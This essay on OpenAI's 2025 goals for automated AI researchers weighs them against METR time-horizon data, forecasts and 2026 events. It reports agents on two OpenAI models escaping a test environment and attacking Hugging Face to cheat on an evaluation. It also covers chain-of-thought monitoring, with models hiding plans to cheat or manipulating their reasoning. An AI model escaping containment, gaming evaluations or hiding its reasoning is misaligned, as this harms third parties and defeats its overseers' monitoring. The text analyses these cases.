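METR's figure for the best public model at that date, OpenAI's own GPT-5, was 137 minutes, less than half of the five hours. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at 113 minutes, according to results collected in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*. At a doubling every seven months, going from 137 minutes to five hours would take about eight months.

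Much of the gap probably comes from the method. Olympiad problems are self-contained and specify exactly what counts as a correct answer, which suits AI models. Contestants also have five hours for three problems, so a typical problem takes less than the full five hours. Pachocki gave no success rate, and METR's estimates are rough. In November, METR measured OpenAI's next coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes that includes Pachocki's five hours. His figure was high for October, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, launched in November, came close to it at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an even wider range, Aigazine reported.

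He expected the horizon to keep growing through better algorithms and more test-time compute, the computing power a model uses to think about a problem. He said models still used little compute on an answer compared with what a scientific breakthrough would be worth. People should be willing to use entire data centres for a breakthrough, he said, which left "orders and orders of magnitude to go". Under Altman's February formula, though, each tenfold increase in resources adds only the same fixed amount of intelligence.

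### The intern and the researcher

Pachocki then said that by September 2026 OpenAI planned to have AI research interns that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a significant amount of compute. By March 2028 it wanted a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", which he also called a "fully automated AI researcher". Altman restated the goals a few minutes later as "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" and "a legitimate AI researcher". The next day, Altman wrote on X that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and that the March 2028 goal was "a true automated AI researcher" (post reproduced in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*).

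Altman and Pachocki both hedged. Pachocki said the dates might be "quite wrong". Altman said on the livestream that "we may be totally wrong" and that OpenAI had missed goals "miserably" before. In the post, he wrote, "We may totally fail at this goal". He called the dates "plausible", while Pachocki said OpenAI plans and organises its work around them. An executive who gave the second goal a 30 percent chance could sincerely say all of this.

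Neither speaker said how long a task the intern should be able to do, how often it should succeed, or who would judge. "Meaningfully accelerate" could mean 10 percent or 100 percent. The hundreds of thousands of GPUs make the goal vaguer still, because even a mediocre intern could speed up research if OpenAI ran enough copies. When a viewer asked about AGI, Altman answered that it was more useful to set a goal for March 2028 "and define what that means" than to find a definition of AGI that satisfies everyone. An automated researcher is a narrower target than AGI, but he did not define it then. OpenAI defined the intern in 2026, in the same announcement where it said it had reached the goal.

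The table uses METR's trend to roughly estimate what the dates implied. It starts in October 2025 with either METR's figure or Pachocki's and assumes that the figure doubles every seven months, the long-run average, or every five, to allow for faster recent progress.

| Horizon in October 2025 | Doubling time | September 2026 | March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 17 minutes (METR) | 7 months | 7 hours | 40 hours |
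| 2 hours 17 minutes (METR) | 5 months | 10 hours | 127 hours |
| 5 hours (Pachocki) | 7 months | 15 hours | 88 hours |
| 5 hours (Pachocki) | 5 months | 23 hours | 279 hours |

The September 2026 figures are equivalent to one to three working days, a reasonable assignment for an intern. The March 2028 figures are equivalent to one to seven working weeks. Larger research projects often take months, and a researcher who fails half the time needs somebody to check the results. So the first goal needed little more than for the existing trend to continue, but the second probably needed faster progress, presumably because AI would by then be doing more of the research.

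AI could already do some of an intern's work. Kellogg's thread includes a post from a developer who had handed most experiments to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The post shows Codex managing 16 runs at once and explaining why two had crashed.

### The safety plan

Pachocki presented safety as five layers, starting inside the model and working outwards. The first, value alignment, concerns what an AI system fundamentally cares about and what it does when its objectives are unclear or conflict. Goal alignment covers how it follows instructions, and reliability covers whether it handles easy tasks dependably and expresses uncertainty on hard ones. Adversarial robustness is resistance to deliberate attacks. The last layer, systemic safety, consists of protections that work even if the AI is neither clever nor well aligned, such as limits on the data and devices it can use. Pachocki considered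 value alignment the most important long-term question for superintelligence, because people cannot write complete instructions for a system working on problems at or beyond the limits of human ability.

In the technique Pachocki described in most detail, OpenAI leaves parts of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, unsupervised during training. If trainers penalised a model for writing down a plan to cheat, it might learn to omit the plan and cheat anyway. Leaving the reasoning alone gives researchers a better chance of spotting the plan. This is also why ChatGPT shows users a summary of the reasoning. Pachocki thought that if the full text were always visible, it would become part of the product and OpenAI would find it hard not to start training it.

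Pachocki reported promising results but called the approach "somewhat fragile" and said nobody could guarantee it would work. The approach is also a way of finding misalignment, so researchers would still have to fix whatever they found. He said value alignment was not solved. OpenAI had set two dates for capabilities but had set no date for safety. Pachocki did not say what evidence would be enough to let an automated researcher start work.

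When a viewer asked about cooperation with rival labs, Altman welcomed collaboration and said one could imagine the whole world wanting to study the matter carefully together "before we hit a recursive self-improvement phase". An automated AI researcher could well begin that phase, and OpenAI hoped to have one in 29 months. Altman did not offer to delay that goal for such a study.

### Fundraising and the public interest

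The livestream covered a good deal of corporate news as well as the goals. OpenAI had completed a restructuring that day. This left a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The foundation initially owned about 26 percent of the corporation. Bellan (2025) pointed out in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* that the new structure made it easier to raise capital.

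OpenAI needed a great deal of capital. Altman put its commitments at a little over 30 gigawatts of infrastructure, or about $1.4 trillion over many years. (OpenAI later cut this to roughly $600 billion through 2030, according to AI Productivity.) He hoped to lower the price of a gigawatt to about $20 billion over the equipment's five-year life, less than half of what the existing commitments imply. Even at that price, the gigawatt a week envisioned for the factory in "Abundant Intelligence" would cost about $1 trillion a year. Altman told viewers that OpenAI would eventually need hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue and that a stock market listing was its most likely path.

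There is a good case that the dates served fundraising. Investors who believe that OpenAI will automate research by 2028 have a reason to pay for data centres now, and Altman made the connection himself, saying that if Pachocki's work succeeded, OpenAI would need "much more than this". He also gave a generous figure for the fall in the price of a unit of intelligence, about 40-fold a year, which was four times the rate in his February essay.

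Altman wrote on 29 October that disclosing the goals was in the public interest because their potential effects were so extraordinary. Some evidence supports this explanation. *The Gentle Singularity; the Fast Takeoff* quotes Pachocki describing an automated researcher as the aim of OpenAI's research programme in September 2025, before the company announced any dates, so OpenAI did not invent the goal for the livestream. The company also risked some public embarrassment if it missed a target only 11 months away. If a company does intend to automate its own AI research, governments and the public are better off knowing.

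Both motives could have been at work, and either would have produced much the same livestream. The best evidence that the motive was not purely public-spirited is that outsiders could do little with the disclosure. A government trying to prepare would want to know how likely OpenAI thought it was to meet the goals and how anyone could tell if it had. The hedges and the lack of a clear test for success reduced the risk of embarrassment.

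### How forecasters received the dates

Forecasters first had to decide whether the dates were forecasts, since Pachocki had spoken of "internal goals". The Information asked in a headline the next day how realistic the 2028 timeline was, and its reporter Stephanie Palazzolo called Pachocki's statement a "very specific prediction". She described an automated researcher as a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI and one reason OpenAI had concentrated on coding.

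Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had already drafted *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a critique of Anthropic's bolder forecast, when OpenAI announced its dates. In a note added before publication on 3 November, he wrote that it was unclear how confident OpenAI was and whether the dates were a prediction or just "an ambitious goal". He thought his arguments against Anthropic's forecast mostly applied to OpenAI's as well.

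Greenblatt gave a 6 percent chance to Anthropic's forecast of AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. He had estimated around a 15 percent chance that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2028, nine months after OpenAI's date, and in 2026 he raised that to just under 30 percent. Both estimates appear in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

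"AI 2027", a widely read scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over its own development during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland both co-wrote it. They were also more cautious than OpenAI, and were pushing back their dates for AGI in the months when OpenAI was setting its own goals. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records their median dates, by which they thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived. Kokotajlo's moved from 2027 in January 2025 to "around 2030" in November, and Lifland's moved from 2031 in April to 2035 in November.

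| Source | Milestone | View in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI at or above Nobel level in most fields | Expected by early 2027 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Goal of March 2028 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | About 15 percent by the end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AGI | Median around 2030 |
| Lifland | AGI | Median 2035 |

The rows date different milestones, so they don't directly conflict. An automated researcher might well come before AGI. If OpenAI met its March 2028 goal, Kokotajlo's 2030 forecast would put AGI nearly two years later. Lifland's 2035 forecast is harder to reconcile with that goal, unless getting from automated research to AGI takes seven years.

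Greenblatt argued mainly that the trend pointed to later dates. Extending METR's results, he expected a horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, or only 3 hours if the model had to succeed 80 percent of the time. He guessed that horizons on real engineering work inside AI companies were about half as long as on METR's tasks, which are tidier and easier to check. METR also compares models with good engineers, but full automation requires beating the best engineers on the hardest problems. AI has often needed more than a year to get from the first level to the second. He did not expect partial automation to close the gap quickly either, estimating that even if AI made engineers ten times faster, overall AI progress might speed up by only about 70 percent.

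He took seriously one counterargument, that progress might outpace a trend based largely on models that were hardly agents. Eighteen months earlier, AI agents could barely do software engineering, and companies had not yet tried hard to train them on long tasks. This made him less certain, but he still thought slower progress was more likely.

Greenblatt doubted the researcher goal much more than the intern goal. He expected that by early 2027 AI could usually complete tasks that take a skilled research engineer a full day, and might make research engineering about twice as fast. That is close to OpenAI's goal of an intern that meaningfully accelerates researchers, only a few months after the company's target date.

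Other sceptics doubted that benchmarks were a good guide. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the startup Mechanize, who had publicly argued that AGI was decades away. They disagreed largely about how much rising benchmark scores indicate progress towards human-level AI. In Erdil's view, models could match the steepest row of the extrapolation above and still be far from replacing a researcher.

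## 2026: the forecasts compared with events

OpenAI's first dated goal was due in September 2026. On the October 2025 livestream, Pachocki had promised AI research interns that would "meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's researchers, but he didn't describe their tasks. He was more specific in a March 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reports that OpenAI now meant an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks that take a person a few days.

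On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the goal met. It defined an intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The phrase "under human direction" replaced "autonomous". The definition sets no success rate and leaves people to choose the problem and catch the mistakes. It also drops the promise to speed up research, although the post says elsewhere that many OpenAI staff had the impression that agents were doing so.

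### Usage and success rates

At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, that researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as "more than three days of research output", but *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) explained that the figure measures running time. An agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug still counts as a full workday.

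Usage kept growing. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimates the growth from the value of usage at list prices, which reached a median of $2,400 a day by October. Running time grew more slowly, to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, so some of the extra spending probably went on more expensive models.

Even productive agents may speed up research less than one would expect from these numbers, because the work they can't do ends up taking most of the time. Suppose coding and running experiments fill 60 percent of a researcher's week, and agents make that part ten times faster. The week's work then takes 46 percent as long, so the researcher is only about 2.2 times faster. OpenAI similarly warned about bottlenecks and added that computing power limits research too. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but its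 researchers also had far more computing power than in 2025.

Success rates are better evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how delegated tasks turned out and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. In the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

On 18 November OpenAI published a second instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimated how often agents succeeded without any help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25 percent at writing the code that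 runs models and serves them to users.

Rates like these are useful to a researcher who checks the results. If the researcher hands over ten three-hour tasks and spends half an hour checking each one, checking takes five hours. The four or five finished tasks save about 14 hours, for a net gain of about nine.

An unsupervised intern would be much less useful. If a project needs five tasks in a row and each has an independent 46 percent chance of success, the whole project succeeds about 2 percent of the time. Even at 79 percent per task, it succeeds less than a third of the time. OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is a system that delivers larger projects by itself, which would need much higher success rates or the ability to notice and repair its own mistakes.

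### OpenAI as its own examiner

OpenAI wrote the definition, collected the evidence and announced the result. AInauten's *Research acceleration* called the numbers "self reported data from a vendor selling agents". OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rising success rates could partly reflect better task choices. The headline figures only cover tasks of up to eight hours, although the definition mentions tasks that take a few days.

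Still, OpenAI probably would not have published the 25 percent figure, or its researchers' complaints about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment, if it only wanted to impress. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes the interviews in which the researchers made these complaints. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra around the time of the September post, and the researchers credited people with the ideas behind it that they discussed. They said Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

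The best sign that agents speed up research may be a survey of 101 people at OpenAI. The median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but people who found the agents a nuisance would not have answered that way. OpenAI can reasonably claim to have built an intern that needs supervision, but its claim about tasks lasting several days has less support.

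### Outside measurements

METR's latest results support OpenAI's account of fast progress. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. When Pachocki spoke in October 2025, the longest time horizon METR had measured was 2 hours 17 minutes. Doubling every seven months would have raised it to only about eight hours by November 2026. Greenblatt, who had doubted the companies' dates, had expected about 16 hours by the end of the year.

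*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Trainers can reward a model automatically for a correct proof or a working program, but rewarding it for choosing a good research direction is much harder. An intern can leave such choices to a supervisor, but an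 automated researcher would have to make many of them itself.

Time horizons are much shorter on real work than on tests. A curve like METR's, drawn through OpenAI's two October success rates, reaches 50 percent at a little over two hours, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours and less than half of the five hours Pachocki had claimed a year earlier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found an even larger gap at 80 percent success, where horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one. Greenblatt had guessed that horizons on real engineering work would be about half as long as on METR's tasks.

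### The other dated claims

| Due | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Agents might "join the workforce" | About a year early |
| 2026 | Systems that "figure out novel insights" | Came true, far beyond what Altman suggested |
| September 2026 | Automated AI research intern | Met, by OpenAI's definition |
| 2027 | Robots that do real-world tasks | Not yet due |
| About 2027 | Discoveries people cannot make on their own | Arguably met |
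| March 2028 | Automated AI researcher | Not yet due |
| January 2029 | AGI | Not yet due, and no agreed test |
| 2030 | Models that do things people cannot | Arguably met |
| 2030 to 2038 | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | Not yet due |
| 2035 | Space colonisation begins, or high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces arrive | Not yet due |

Altman hedged his forecast about the workforce in January 2025, but by June he wrote that agents doing real cognitive work had arrived. Such agents existed, but few people relied on them then, even at OpenAI and even for programming, which agents do best. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. In *Research acceleration*, a blog post about the September report, Willison (2026) called 2026 the year that agentic engineering "really took off", at OpenAI and almost everywhere else.

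Altman was much too cautious about novel insights, expecting only small ones in limited cases. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximations unless a whole class of famously hard problems can also be solved efficiently. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. That is a novel insight by any ordinary standard. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, followed in November.

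The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has a version that a computer can check line by line, which rules out such errors.

AI also contributed to discoveries outside pure mathematics. In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures designed to resist forgery by quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

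These results also bear on Altman's Berlin forecast of discoveries that people could not make on their own. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, but that doesn't show they never would have. His forecast for 2030, that models would do "things that we ourselves cannot do", is hard to test for the same reason. Both forecasts came true early if failing for generations counts as being unable.

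### "Gentle"

Altman had expected the transition to feel "impressive but manageable", but in July 2026 agents running on two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that on a podcast released days later, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and predicted that superintelligent AI would be "hugely positive". Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disputed that this was the singularity. He argued that in a singularity AI would set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these agents were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Altman still gave no test that would distinguish the singularity from very fast progress.

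Pachocki (2026) was much more worried. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published on the day it declared the intern goal met, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until companies and governments had agreed on shared safety standards.

One reason was that monitoring a model's chain of thought, the safety technique he had described on the livestream, was getting less reliable. The technique depends on leaving the reasoning unsupervised in training, but agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI often has to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing out any reasoning.

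Pachocki was also more confident about the technology than he had been on the livestream. He now had "a strong expectation" that the pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He said OpenAI was steering its research in that direction because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier, though he did not think rapid acceleration was the right choice for the field as a whole. Kahn noticed a circularity in the essay, since Pachocki's strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need them as a defence against other AI.

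OpenAI did slow down for a while. After the break-in, it paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted work on the Astra models because of their possible hacking ability. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59 percent, but work on other models took up about 85 percent of the computing power this freed. Slowing work on only the most dangerous model may therefore do little to slow a company's research overall.

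### Forecasters on March 2028

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and so did Todd. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

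Altman's forecast about agents fits that rule, but his forecast about novel insights was too modest. OpenAI set its March 2028 goal 29 months in advance. If the same ratio holds over this longer period, an automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and January 2033. This crude calculation suggests that the goal should be taken seriously, but that the date should not be treated as likely.

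In response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), some forecasters now expect OpenAI's milestone, or something beyond it, even sooner. The assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

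Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated what such a speed-up would require. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve perhaps two to three times faster for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter about equally, so that output grows with the square root of labour when computing power is fixed. Doubling or tripling output then takes four to nine times the labour. Since good ideas get harder to find, she settled on roughly tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff reported informally. If the acceleration compounds, she wrote, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

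The "AI 2027" team moved its dates later during 2025, but in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved them much earlier. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than swap its AI for a team of the world's best. This is a higher bar than OpenAI's goal for March 2028, and they expect it to be met sooner. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Pachocki hopes for such a slowdown, and it could make OpenAI miss its date even if the technology would otherwise have been ready.

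Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an AI podcast, also changed his mind in November. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers Patel's new forecast and that of Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who thought AI systems might take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause.

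Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, expects fast progress but no explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, Naam (2026) estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple version of such a loop, each gain would produce a further gain a tenth to a fifth as large, adding only 11 to 25 percent in total to the original improvement. He conceded that he could be wrong, because forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI. METR's finding, released six weeks later, suggests that the loop is stronger than he estimated, but it does not refute him, because AI could double the pace of research once without setting off further doublings.

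Ege Erdil also remains doubtful. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, he gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040, which may seem early given that he had publicly argued that AGI was decades away.
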